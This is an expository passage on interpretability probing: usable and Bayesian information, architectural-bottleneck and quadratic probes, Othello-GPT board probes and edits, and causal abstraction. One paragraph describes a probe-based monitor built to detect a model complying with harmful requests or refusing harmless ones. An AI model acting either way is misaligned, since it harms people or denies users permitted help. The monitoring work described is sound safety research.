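Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when a network processes its input. Suppose the activation is two independent, balanced bits $(a, b)$, the label is their XOR, and $\mathcal V$ is the set of linear probes. Let $s$ be a probe's "yes" score minus its "no" score. Because the probe is linear, $s$ has the same sum over the two "yes" points as over the two "no" points, so if we flip its sign at the "no" points, the average over all four points is zero. The loss is a convex function of this signed score and equals 1 bit at zero, so the average loss is at least 1 bit. The label's uncertainty is also 1 bit, so the activation has no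 usable information about the label for linear probes.

Suppose the next layer adds the entry $c = \max(0, a + b - 1)$, which is 1 only if both bits are 1. The XOR equals $a + b - 2c$, so a linear probe can now predict it, with a loss as close to zero as desired if its weights are large enough. The usable information for linear probes has risen from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information has stayed at 1 bit. For MLP probes with two hidden units, the usable information was already 1 bit before this layer, so a researcher who used only those probes would not notice the change.

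Each hidden width has its own quantity, which never decreases as the width increases. For a finite set of texts with distinct activations, universality implies that these quantities approach the mutual information as the width increases. It doesn't determine the value at width 64. That value depends on how the probed network arranges its activations, so we can learn something about the network from it.

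Limiting the family also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues bound the gap between the usable information and its estimate from $n$ examples. One term of the bound depends on the richness of the family, and the other is $2B\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ if every log-probability is at most $B$ in absolute value. With 10,000 examples, $B = 5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term alone is about 0.3 nats, or 0.44 bits, so the guarantee is loose at ordinary sample sizes.

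The bound also assumes that we can find the best probe for the training data. In the earlier example with 1,000 bits, the parity of six of them has 1 bit of usable information for the family of MLPs with six hidden units, because suitable weights exist. Gradient training might never find those weights. Usable information is therefore what the best probe in the family could extract, and a trained probe can score well below that.

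### Information that a learner can extract from limited data

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, limit the data instead of the probe. They imagine a learner that starts with a prior distribution over probe weights and updates it on a set $D_n$ of $n$ labelled examples. The *Bayesian mutual information* is

$$I_\theta(X \to Y \mid D_n) = H_\theta(Y \mid D_n) - H_\theta(Y \mid X, D_n),$$

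where both terms are the learner's average loss under the true distribution, first without the activation and then with it. More data can increase this quantity, and so can useful processing.

Bayesian mutual information can also be negative. Suppose that $X$ and $Y$ are independent fair coin tosses, but the learner's prior puts the probability that they match at 2/3. Without looking at $X$, the learner predicts $Y$ with a loss of 1 bit. After looking at $X$, it gives the correct answer a probability of 2/3 half the time and 1/3 the other half, for an average loss of about 1.085 bits. The Bayesian mutual information is therefore about −0.085 bits. In this framework, the negative gains in Turkish or Finnish are not paradoxical, because a richer representation can be worse for a learner with little data.

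Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on 50 dataset sizes per language, from a single example to a whole corpus. The probes had up to two hidden layers, with widths between 32 and 1,024. For grammatical relations in English, activations from BERT and similar models gave negative information on the smallest datasets because the probes overfitted, while fastText vectors gave positive information. In part-of-speech tagging, random word vectors slowly approached the fastText results as the data grew. Random and fastText vectors both identify the word, so the difference was in how many examples the probe needed.

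Under standard conditions, as $n$ grows, the quantity converges to the mutual information if the true distribution is among those the learner considers possible, and otherwise to the usable information for the learner's family. A strong enough learner with unlimited data thus brings back the original collapse. Researchers therefore have to look at how quickly the curve rises, which depends on the prior as well as the network. Pimentel and Cotterell object that restricting probes to linear ones seems arbitrary, but the network doesn't determine the choice of a Gaussian prior over an MLP's weights either.

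The experiments also departed from the theory, which assumes a Bayesian learner that averages over all possible weights and so can't get stuck on a plateau. The probes used a single set of weights found by gradient training, so the measured curves include any failures of that training.

### A probe built like part of the network

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose limiting the probe according to the network's own architecture. To measure what a component could extract from the activations it receives, the probe should have exactly the same form as that component. The final layer of a language model is a linear map followed by a conversion of scores to probabilities, so under this principle the probe there should be linear, though probes for other components may need a different form.

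They applied it to attention heads, the components through which a transformer moves information between words. For words $i$ and $j$ with activations $x_i$ and $x_j$, a head computes

$$\alpha_{ij} = (Kx_i)\cdot(Qx_j), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\alpha_{ij'}}},$$

where $K$ and $Q$ are matrices. The probe trains new versions of these matrices, of the same size as the network's own. It gives each possible dependency tree a probability proportional to the product of the weights $w_{ij}$ along its edges. A classical result, the matrix–tree theorem, makes it possible to sum over all trees without listing them.

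The English text carried an estimated 31.2 bits about the average sentence's tree. The probe extracted 28.0 of them from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, each at the model's best layer. It did much worse on an untrained BERT. A more restricted probe with $K = Q$, similar to earlier probes for syntax, extracted at most 23 bits. Using only the restricted probe would therefore have led to an underestimate of what an attention head could extract.

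The principle is about what a component *could* extract after retraining. When Pimentel and colleagues replaced the probe's trained attention weights with BERT's own, no head's weights strongly resembled syntax trees. Each head may use part of the tree, or the heads may not use most of the syntactic information.

The natural counterpart of an MLP probe is a transformer's feed-forward block, which also has one hidden layer. In Llama 3.1 8B this layer has 14,336 units, which are more elaborate than ReLUs. A ReLU probe of the same width could memorise any yes/no labels on about 39 million activations in general position, using the three-unit construction described earlier. A probe that follows the principle can therefore be very strong. The principle also doesn't justify the common choice of 64 units, because no component of the network has that shape.

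### Probes that do not depend on the coordinates

Lee and Kondor derive a limit on probes from a symmetry. Suppose two language models give the same output scores on every input. Each computes its scores by multiplying its final activation by a matrix, so $\Lambda x = \Lambda_* x_*$. If both activations have $d$ entries, the matrices have rank $d$ and the activations span the whole space, we can keep the same $d$ rows of each matrix so that both become invertible, and solve for $x_*$. The two models' final activations therefore differ only by an invertible linear map. Allowing constants in the output layer adds a shift, which gives an *affine* change of coordinates, $x \mapsto Ax + b$.

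Lee and Kondor argue that since the coordinates are to this extent arbitrary, changing them should not affect what a family of probes can compute. They also want probes to be simple, which they define as belonging to a finite-dimensional linear space, so that sums and multiples of allowed probes are also allowed. They prove that the only non-zero spaces of continuous scores that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are the case of degree one.

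A stable space that contains the ReLU $\max(0, x_1)$ must also contain $\max(0, x_1 - b)$ for every $b$. Each of these functions bends at a different place, so none is a weighted sum of finitely many others, and the space is infinite-dimensional. By contrast, the shifted copies of $x_1^2$ all lie in a three-dimensional space, because $(x_1 - b)^2 = x_1^2 - 2bx_1 + b^2$.

ReLU probes of a fixed width meet the first condition. Replacing $x$ with $Ax + b$ turns the hidden layer's input $W_1x + b_1$ into $(W_1A)x + (W_1b + b_1)$, which is still the input of a hidden layer with $m$ units. However, these probes do not form a linear space, because, as noted earlier, adding two of them can require a wider hidden layer. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) proves more generally that the functions computed by networks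 of a fixed size form a highly non-convex set, whereas every linear space is convex. Lee and Kondor's theorem therefore does not rule out narrow MLP probes.

Nor does belonging to a finite-dimensional linear space make a probe weak. With 4,096 inputs, a general quadratic probe has 8,394,753 coefficients, and its VC dimension is the same number. The earlier upper bound for a 64-unit ReLU probe was about 6.6 million. By this measure the quadratic probe, which the theorem allows, is more flexible than the narrow MLP. For this reason, Lee and Kondor recommend a much smaller quadratic family,

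$$f(x) = \alpha\,(u\cdot x + u_0)(v \cdot x + v_0) + w \cdot x + w_0,$$

which multiplies two weighted sums and adds a third. This "rank-1" family is stable under affine changes too, but it isn't a linear space either, because the sum of two such products generally has rank 2. Their preferred probes thus violate the same condition as narrow ReLU networks, although they do lie inside a finite-dimensional space that meets it.

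Lee and Kondor prove the symmetry only for the final layer, and they note that earlier layers may have other symmetries. Most probing studies include earlier layers.

Coordinates can still affect training, even when the probe family is stable under coordinate changes. Lee and Kondor retrained several probes on a compressed version of a small model's activations in 20 random affine coordinate systems. The rank-1 quadratic probe had an average AUC of 0.985, which varied by 0.001 between coordinate systems. An MLP with a matched number of parameters averaged 0.848 and varied by 0.188. Since the MLP could represent the same functions in every coordinate system, the variation must have come from training. These results are a good practical argument for the quadratic probe on such tasks.

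### Where quadratic probes help

Lee and Kondor's largest gains on language data were for subject–verb agreement. They trained 30 linear probes for simple grammatical properties, such as whether a word is plural, then combined the 60 scores for a subject and a verb to predict whether the two words agree in number. For three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, a linear combination reached AUCs of 0.733, 0.740 and 0.755. The rank-1 quadratic reached 0.901, 0.930 and 0.955, which is 0.17 to 0.20 higher. A full quadratic reached only 0.819 to 0.872 because it overfitted.

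The label is positive when two yes/no properties are equal, which is the opposite of their XOR, so a product helps, as expected. More importantly, Lee and Kondor always took the subject and the verb from different sentences, so that the probe could not exploit other features of a shared sentence. The network therefore never processed the two words together and can't have computed whether they agree. The whole gain comes from computation in the probe, even though the probe is small and insensitive to the choice of coordinates.

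The gains were much smaller for properties of a single word. Quadratic probes improved the AUC by 0.2 to 2.0 points for combinations such as "singular noun that is the subject". A full quadratic probe on the smallest model classified words as singular or plural with a balanced accuracy of 0.917, compared with 0.919 for a linear probe.

Sometimes it doesn't matter whether the network or the probe does the computation. Lee and Kondor also built a monitor to detect when a model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. This too is an XOR-like combination of two features, the risk in the request and the refusal in the response, and the rank-1 quadratic raised the AUC from 0.906 to 0.976. A monitor only has to predict well, so its developer has good reason to use the strongest probe that generalises.

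### One result, several conclusions

Suppose that a 64-unit MLP probe predicts the XOR of two balanced properties of a text with a loss of 0.1 bits on a large set of new examples, while a linear probe has a loss of 1 bit. Each position supports a different conclusion:

| Position | What the MLP's success supports |
|---|---|
| Mutual information (Pimentel and colleagues, 2020) | The activation carries at least 0.9 bits about the XOR. If the text so far determines both properties and activations are distinct, this was certain in advance. |
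| Usable information (Xu and colleagues) | Probes with 64 hidden units can use at least 0.9 bits. Linear probes can apparently use none. |
| Bayesian mutual information (Pimentel and Cotterell) | A learner of this kind extracts 0.9 bits from this number of examples. Comparing layers requires the whole learning curve. |
| Architectural bottleneck (Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) | A component that can compute everything the probe can could extract at least 0.9 bits. The linear output layer could not. |
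| Affine stability (Lee and Kondor) | An equally good 64-unit probe exists in any affine coordinate system, though training may not find it. |

Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so bad local minima can't explain the linear probe's failure. With enough data, the failure suggests that the network has not made the XOR linearly readable. The network may still have computed the XOR in some other form, and the MLP's loss can't show whether it did.

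## Do interventions on the model settle what a non-linear probe has found?

Researchers can test what a probe has found by changing the network's activation until the probe's prediction changes, letting the network continue from there, and checking whether its output changes to match. If it does, the network uses something the probe reads. In the best-known case, a network trained on the board game Othello, the intervention worked, but the researchers still misjudged how the network represented the board.

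### Probing for the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-tile board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can change tiles far from the new disc, so reconstructing the board from a list of moves takes some work.

For *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and activations of 512 entries, on 20 million random Othello games. It received only the sequence of tiles played and had to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions after training, compared with 93.29% before. Memorised games can't explain this result, because a version trained without any games that open on C4, one of the four possible first moves, had an error rate of 0.02%.

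They then trained probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. The table gives the range of error rates across the eight layers, in per cent.

| Probe | Trained network | Randomised network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4 to 23.1 | 26.7 to 28.9 |
| MLP | 1.7 to 11.3 | 25.4 to 26.4 |

Kenneth Li and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with the number of hidden units. The example command in their code, which the later project *othello-gpt-probing* reproduces, trains an MLP with 64 hidden units. A probe of that width ignores at least 448 of the 512 directions in the activation.

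On the randomised network, the MLP was barely more accurate than the linear probe. Both had about the error rate we would expect from a probe that identifies the occupied tiles but guesses their colours. Such a probe is wrong about a quarter of the time, because about half the tiles are occupied on average. Identifying the occupied tiles is easy, because a tile outside the centre is occupied exactly when it appears in the list of moves.

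A wide enough MLP could probably compute the board from the randomised network's activations too, but these MLPs, trained this way, did not. The baseline is therefore good evidence that the probe didn't reconstruct the trained network's board from the raw moves by itself. It doesn't rule out that the trained network did most of the computation and the probe did a short final step, because a probe that fails at a long computation may still succeed at a short one.

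### Editing the board

To test whether the network used the board, Kenneth Li and colleagues changed one tile at a time. Let $B'$ be the board with that tile changed. They kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activation $x$ by gradient descent,

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probe's prediction, $L$ is its loss when $B'$ counts as the correct board, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also draw on information that the first edit has not touched.

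If $B'$ has $N$ legal moves, the network's $N$ highest-ranked predictions should be exactly those moves. Kenneth Li and colleagues counted as errors both the illegal moves among these predictions and the legal moves missing from them. In 1,000 test positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000, where no legal game could reach the edited board, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

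This is strong evidence that the network uses the information the probe decodes. The researchers trained the probe only to predict boards, so its effect on the moves was a separate test, though they did choose the starting layer that gave the best results. The edits on unreachable boards also show that the network can apply the rules to a position it can't have seen in training.

The paper concludes that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". The edits seemed to support this because the researchers had made them through a non-linear probe. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda recalls expecting a linear representation but treating the successful edits as moderate evidence against one.

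### The same board, read linearly

Nanda found a neuron that seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2, but only on odd moves. On even moves it responded to the same pattern with the colours swapped. This suggested that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. That makes sense for a network that predicts both players' moves, because swapping all the colours along with the turn leaves the legal moves unchanged. Linear probes trained only on odd moves, or only on even moves, were almost perfect.

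To see how an MLP probe could translate between the two codings, let $v$ be 1 if a tile holds a disc of the player to move, $-1$ if it holds an opponent's disc, and 0 if it is empty. Let $t$ be 1 on Black's turn and $-1$ on White's. The product $vt$ is then 1 for a black disc, $-1$ for a white one and 0 for an empty tile. For occupied tiles this is the exclusive-or problem again, so a linear probe can't compute the colour from $v$ and $t$. A few hidden units can, because

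$$vt = |v + 2t| - |2t|.$$

On White's turn, for example, an opponent's disc has $v = t = -1$, so the result is 3 − 2 = 1, which means black. Two ReLU units compute each absolute value, since $|z| = \max(0, z) + \max(0, -z)$. $|2t|$ is always 2 and can be replaced by a constant, so two hidden units per tile are enough. Nanda speculated that the original MLP probes had learned something like this.

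The formula also shows why the successful edits could not settle the question, because an edit through a non-linear probe can be the same as an edit along a linear feature. Suppose the probe uses all four units. If $t$ changes slightly, the two absolute values change by the same amount and their difference stays the same, so the probe's gradient points exactly along the linear direction for $v$. To make a tile black, gradient descent would push the activation towards "mine" on Black's turn and towards "theirs" on White's.

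Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the new coding systematically. At their best layers, linear probes were 75.0% accurate for black, white and empty, but 99.6% accurate for mine, theirs and empty. The original kind of MLP probe reached 98.7% on the colours, so the linear probe with better labels was slightly more accurate than the MLP. (Their randomised baseline is hard to interpret. Its accuracy of 34% to 37% is lower than a probe would get by always answering "empty".)

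Nanda and colleagues also simplified editing by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activation at every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 without an edit. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Zhang, Hazineh and Chiu also found a linear representation of the opposing pieces that influences Othello-GPT's moves.

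The MLP's success showed that the trained network's activations made the board much easier to recover, and the edits showed that the network used this information. The mistake was to infer the form of the representation from the kind of probe that could read it. The linear probe failed because the researchers' labels didn't match the network's coding, while the MLP was flexible enough to recover the board despite the mismatch.

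Whether a representation counts as linear can depend on the labels. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher who probes for distance would call this representation non-linear, but one who probes for squared distance, which appears in Newton's law, would call it linear.

Even the linear edits don't fully explain the mechanism. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses several circuits, including simpler ones late in the game that don't depend on the whole board. Edits still worked in those positions, averaging 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without them. A successful edit therefore shows that a representation can affect the output, but the network may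 have other ways of producing the same output.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Othello edits test one property at a time. *Causal abstraction* is a framework for testing whether a network implements a whole algorithm, including its intermediate steps. For example, a network might have to decide, given two pairs of objects, whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and then compares the two answers. If the network implements this algorithm, some part of its activation should represent whether the left pair matches, and changing that part should have the effect that the algorithm predicts.

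An *interchange intervention* tests this with two inputs. Suppose that in the first, the left pair matches but the right pair doesn't, so the correct answer is "no". In the second, the left pair doesn't match. The researcher runs the network on both inputs, then replaces the part of the first run that supposedly stores whether the left pair matches with the same part of the second run. Now neither pair should count as matching, so the algorithm's answer changes to "yes". *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests in which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

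The relevant part is rarely a fixed set of neurons, so researchers first apply an invertible map $\varphi$ to the activation. Let $\varphi(h) = (z_1, z_2)$ for the first input and $\varphi(h') = (z_1', z_2')$ for the second, where the first part stores the variable. The network then continues from

$$\varphi^{-1}(z_1', z_2).$$

Gradient descent trains $\varphi$ so that the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's. The map has much the same role as a probe, and researchers usually restrict it to linear functions. But it also writes a new activation into the network, and it is trained directly to produce the right output. The Othello probes were not trained to change the network's moves, so their success in doing so is harder to explain as a product of their training.

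### Any algorithm for the task

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues asked what happens when $\varphi$ can be any invertible function. They proved that any network that solves a task can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task, under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for finite texts.
- Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
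- At every layer, each possible output can result from some activation.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order of layers, to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron and still leave one unused in each layer.
- The network gives the correct output for every input.

The theorem covers swaps of values that actual inputs can produce, and it treats activations as exact real numbers. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption holds with probability one for transformers with random initial weights. The third assumption can fail in principle, because some networks can't produce every output, but Sutter and colleagues argue that this rarely matters in practice.

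An unrestricted map can satisfy the theorem by working as a lookup table, regardless of how the network solves the task. Since each input has its own activation, the map can put the variable's value in one coordinate and use the others to record everything else. A swap may create a combination that no input produces. The inverse map can then send this combination to an activation from which the network happens to give the answer the algorithm requires.

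The experiments show that trained maps can do something similar. The first set used a small network, with 16 units per layer, trained to compare two pairs. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm that checks both pairs fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the network stored the intermediate answers in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the answers were stored. The most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy even on networks with random weights, to which the theorem doesn't apply because they don't solve the task.

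The second set used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues used non-linear maps with a hidden size of 64. With these maps, models of every size matched the algorithm almost perfectly when their weights were random. The trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task, also matched it, though less accurately.

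The simpler maps were more informative. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers was almost perfect throughout training, whereas maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own but sometimes exceeded it, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues say this pattern inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis (the view that networks encode information in linear subspaces of the activations), but that they can't justify the inference formally.

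### Existence, learning and new names

Like the universal approximation theorem, this theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists but does not guarantee that training will find it. Sutter and colleagues state this limit, and describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

One of their experiments illustrates the difference. A third algorithm for comparing pairs copies the first object and computes everything else in one step. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% even with the non-linear map. Further experiments suggested that the activations did contain the first object, but that this map was too limited to use it.

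Generalisation is a stricter test. When the training and test sentences contained different names, the learned maps had low accuracy on the test sentences. The maps may have learned which activations make the model output each training name, which would not help with new names. As with probes that memorise words, an ordinary test set with new sentences but familiar names would not reveal this.

Sutter and colleagues compare the problem to the older, unresolved dispute about how complex a probe should be. Using interventions instead of predictions leaves that dispute unresolved, but the question becomes how complex the map should be.

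### Restricting the map

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) defends causal abstraction with a definition on which a network implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of maps. For a network trained to compare two pairs, a rotation of the activation space was enough to reveal the expected algorithm. This is a much stronger result than a match through an arbitrary map, because a rotation can't work as a lookup table.

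They also give an example that shows why the class of maps matters. Suppose a circuit computes whether the left pair matches, and separately computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It never computes whether the right pair matches. An invertible map can still recover this by checking whether the circuit's two values are equal. For example, if the left pair matches and the final answer is "no", the right pair can't match. With this map, the circuit counts as implementing the algorithm that checks each pair separately. But the map makes the comparison, much as an MLP probe computes the exclusive-or. Geiger and colleagues ask whether we should say that such a circuit implements the algorithm.

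For part of a system to represent a property, it must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. By this standard, the Othello evidence is quite strong. The probes show that the activations carry information about the tiles, and the edits show that the network uses it. After an edit, the activations misrepresent the board that the actual moves produced, and the network predicts moves that would be legal on the edited board.

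Neither argument provides a rule for choosing the class of maps. Geiger and colleagues say the choice should depend on what we want from an explanation, and that the best way to approach these questions is through generalisation and prediction. This fits the experiment with new names. A non-linear map that still works on new names, sentence patterns and tasks would be much harder to dismiss than one that works only on familiar ones.

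### Codes that are not lines

Finding better labels made a linear probe work in the Othello case, but it won't always, because some networks use codes that a linear probe can't read. Geiger and colleagues describe experiments from 2024 in which Róbert Csordás and coauthors trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a length, and added the resulting vectors. The researchers called these "onion" representations.

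A simplified version shows why a linear probe fails. Suppose that the first symbol's vector has length 1 and the second's has length 0.1, and that A and B are the only symbols. We want to know whether the second symbol is A. The amount of A in the activation is then:

| Sequence | Amount of A | Is the second symbol A? |
|---|---|---|
| B, B | 0 | no |
| B, A | 0.1 | yes |
| A, B | 1 | no |
| A, A | 1.1 | yes |

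The amounts of A and B always add up to 1.1, so the four activations lie on a line, and the answers alternate along it. No linear probe can get all four right, but the lookup-table construction can with three hidden units. Here the MLP would be reading the network's own encoding, and a researcher who trusted only linear probes would wrongly conclude that the network no longer encoded the second symbol.

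The known cases in large language models are less clear. Joshua Engels and coauthors found the days of the week arranged in a circle, and Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found numbers arranged in a helix. Sutter and colleagues cite both findings as evidence against linear encoding. Geiger and colleagues instead describe the features that Engels and coauthors found as linear but irreducibly multi-dimensional, and wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly.

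How well a linear probe reads a circular representation depends on how the researcher labels the points. If seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, a linear probe with a separate score for each day can identify all of them, because a straight line can separate any one point from the other six. But if the researcher numbers the days from 1 to 7 and trains a linear probe to predict the number, the best fit explains only about 66% of the variance, because days 1 and 7 are neighbours on the circle but far apart in number. An MLP would predict the number better, even though the network's code is simple and a linear probe with different labels could read it.

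Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the map case by case. If there is good reason to expect that the model encodes the property linearly, they suggest restricting the map to linear functions. Otherwise, the researcher may have to compare maps of different complexity and accept a trade-off between complexity and accuracy.
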